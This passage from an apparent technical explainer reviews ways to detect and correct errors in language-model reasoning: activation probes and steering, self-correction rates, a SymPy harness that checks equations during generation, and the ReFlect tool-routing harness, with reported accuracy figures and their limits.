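Steering replaces each hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{w}})\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is $\mathbf{w}$ scaled to length one. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the error component, and larger values reverse it.

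Self-correction failed because the models were poor at fixing wrong answers. Even when an answer key selected only the wrong answers for revision, accuracy rose by one point. For the 3B model, this means that it fixed about 1 of every 40 wrong answers. Since revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points, it must also have turned about 4 of every 60 correct answers wrong. At those rates, revising every answer would raise accuracy only if more than 73% of them were wrong, and the model got 40% wrong.

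Yuan and colleagues compare the probe to a thermometer because it can detect errors but can't fix them. The patching result supports this less strongly than it appears to, because hidden states from one solution may not fit the text of another. In one variant, subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on very few problems. The team didn't try training a model on the signal. A harness could also use a probe to trigger an outside check, which wouldn't depend on the model's ability to repair its own work.

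### Testing equations as the model writes them

A narrower check can avoid predicting failure altogether and look for one kind of error that software can prove or at least demonstrate. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, test equations while the model is still reasoning:

1. Software scans the text for each newly completed equation. It skips apparent definitions, such as $x = \theta/A$, and equations whose two sides contain different variables, since these are often conditions to solve.
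2. SymPy, a program for algebra, calculates both sides. If the equation contains variables, it tries sample values.
3. If the sides disagree, the harness deletes anything the model wrote after the faulty step. It then adds a sentence that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values.
4. The model continues from there. The harness allows at most three such corrections per problem.

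The team ran three models on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, while token use rose by 6% to 7%. The check found a false equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and 21% to 51% of those ended up correct with the interventions.

About half of the harness's corrections probably went to answers that would have been right anyway. It interrupted 53% of Qwen3-30B's answers, but at most $0.72 \times 0.376$, or 27%, of the model's unassisted answers were both wrong and flagged. Some of the answers that didn't need correction contained a slip that the model would have fixed itself, and others may have contained an equation that holds only under the problem's conditions, which SymPy isn't given. The unnecessary corrections seem to have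 done little harm, since accuracy on flagged answers still rose by 10.2 points. Unlike the critic's general warning, the harness's message identifies a line and shows the contradiction. However, Elimelech and colleagues don't compare it with inserting a bare "Wait" at the same points, which can also change a model's answer.

The check can detect a wrong sign or a faulty expansion, but not a misread question, an unsuitable strategy or a correct calculation from a false premise. If the sales agent writes $48{,}200 + 3{,}100 = 51{,}300$, the equation is true, so the check can't detect that refunds don't belong in the total.

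### ReFlect

*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) extends outside checks to several kinds of task. In a preliminary experiment, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model had to pause regularly and review its reasoning. Of 100 reviews, 90 were standard phrases reporting no problem. Huang also reports that nine kinds of check accepted 76% to 98% of wrong answers. One of the nine had access to the correct answer and still accepted 87% of them, so a flaw in the setup may have inflated these figures.

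ReFlect is a harness that uses ordinary code to sort problems by type and send each to a suitable tool. If a tool's check rejects the model's output as malformed or impossible, the harness asks for another. The errors that it can catch depend on the tool:

| Task | What the harness does | Errors it can catch or avoid | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Derives conclusions mechanically from the stated rules | A conclusion that doesn't follow | A rule that it extracted wrongly |
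| Household plans | Tracks objects and checks whether each action is possible | Using an object before picking it up | A workable plan for the wrong goal |
| Mathematics and financial tables | Runs three programs written by the model and takes the most common result | A bug in one program | A misreading shared by most of them |
| Code patches | Checks the patch's format | A malformed patch | A well-formed patch that doesn't fix the bug |

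For one competition problem, the model had to count the different numerators that appear when certain repeating decimals are written as fractions in lowest terms. Several other methods used a formula that counts only some of the numerators, and got the wrong answer. With an early version of ReFlect, the model wrote three programs. Two went through every fraction and printed the correct 392, and the vote discarded the third program's 776. The harness avoided the error by making the model solve the problem another way, without ever diagnosing the faulty formula.

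Six models averaged 25.5% to 35.2% across five types of task without the ReFlect harness, and 41.3% to 56.4% with it. ReFlect rescued 25.1% of failures and spoiled 7.5% of successes, so it should help any model that fails more than 23% of the time. The 25.1% figure probably overstates the real repair rate, because it includes code patches that the harness checked only for format.

The logic tool was the most reliable but had the narrowest scope. It returned true or false for 9 of 50 puzzles and was right each time. The LLM had to answer the other 41.

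Fixed procedures also tend to repeat their mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B gave the same wrong answer every time to 30.6% of the problems it got wrong in three runs with an early version of ReFlect, compared with 8.7% with Reflexion. A harness that detects errors from disagreement between runs would miss these.
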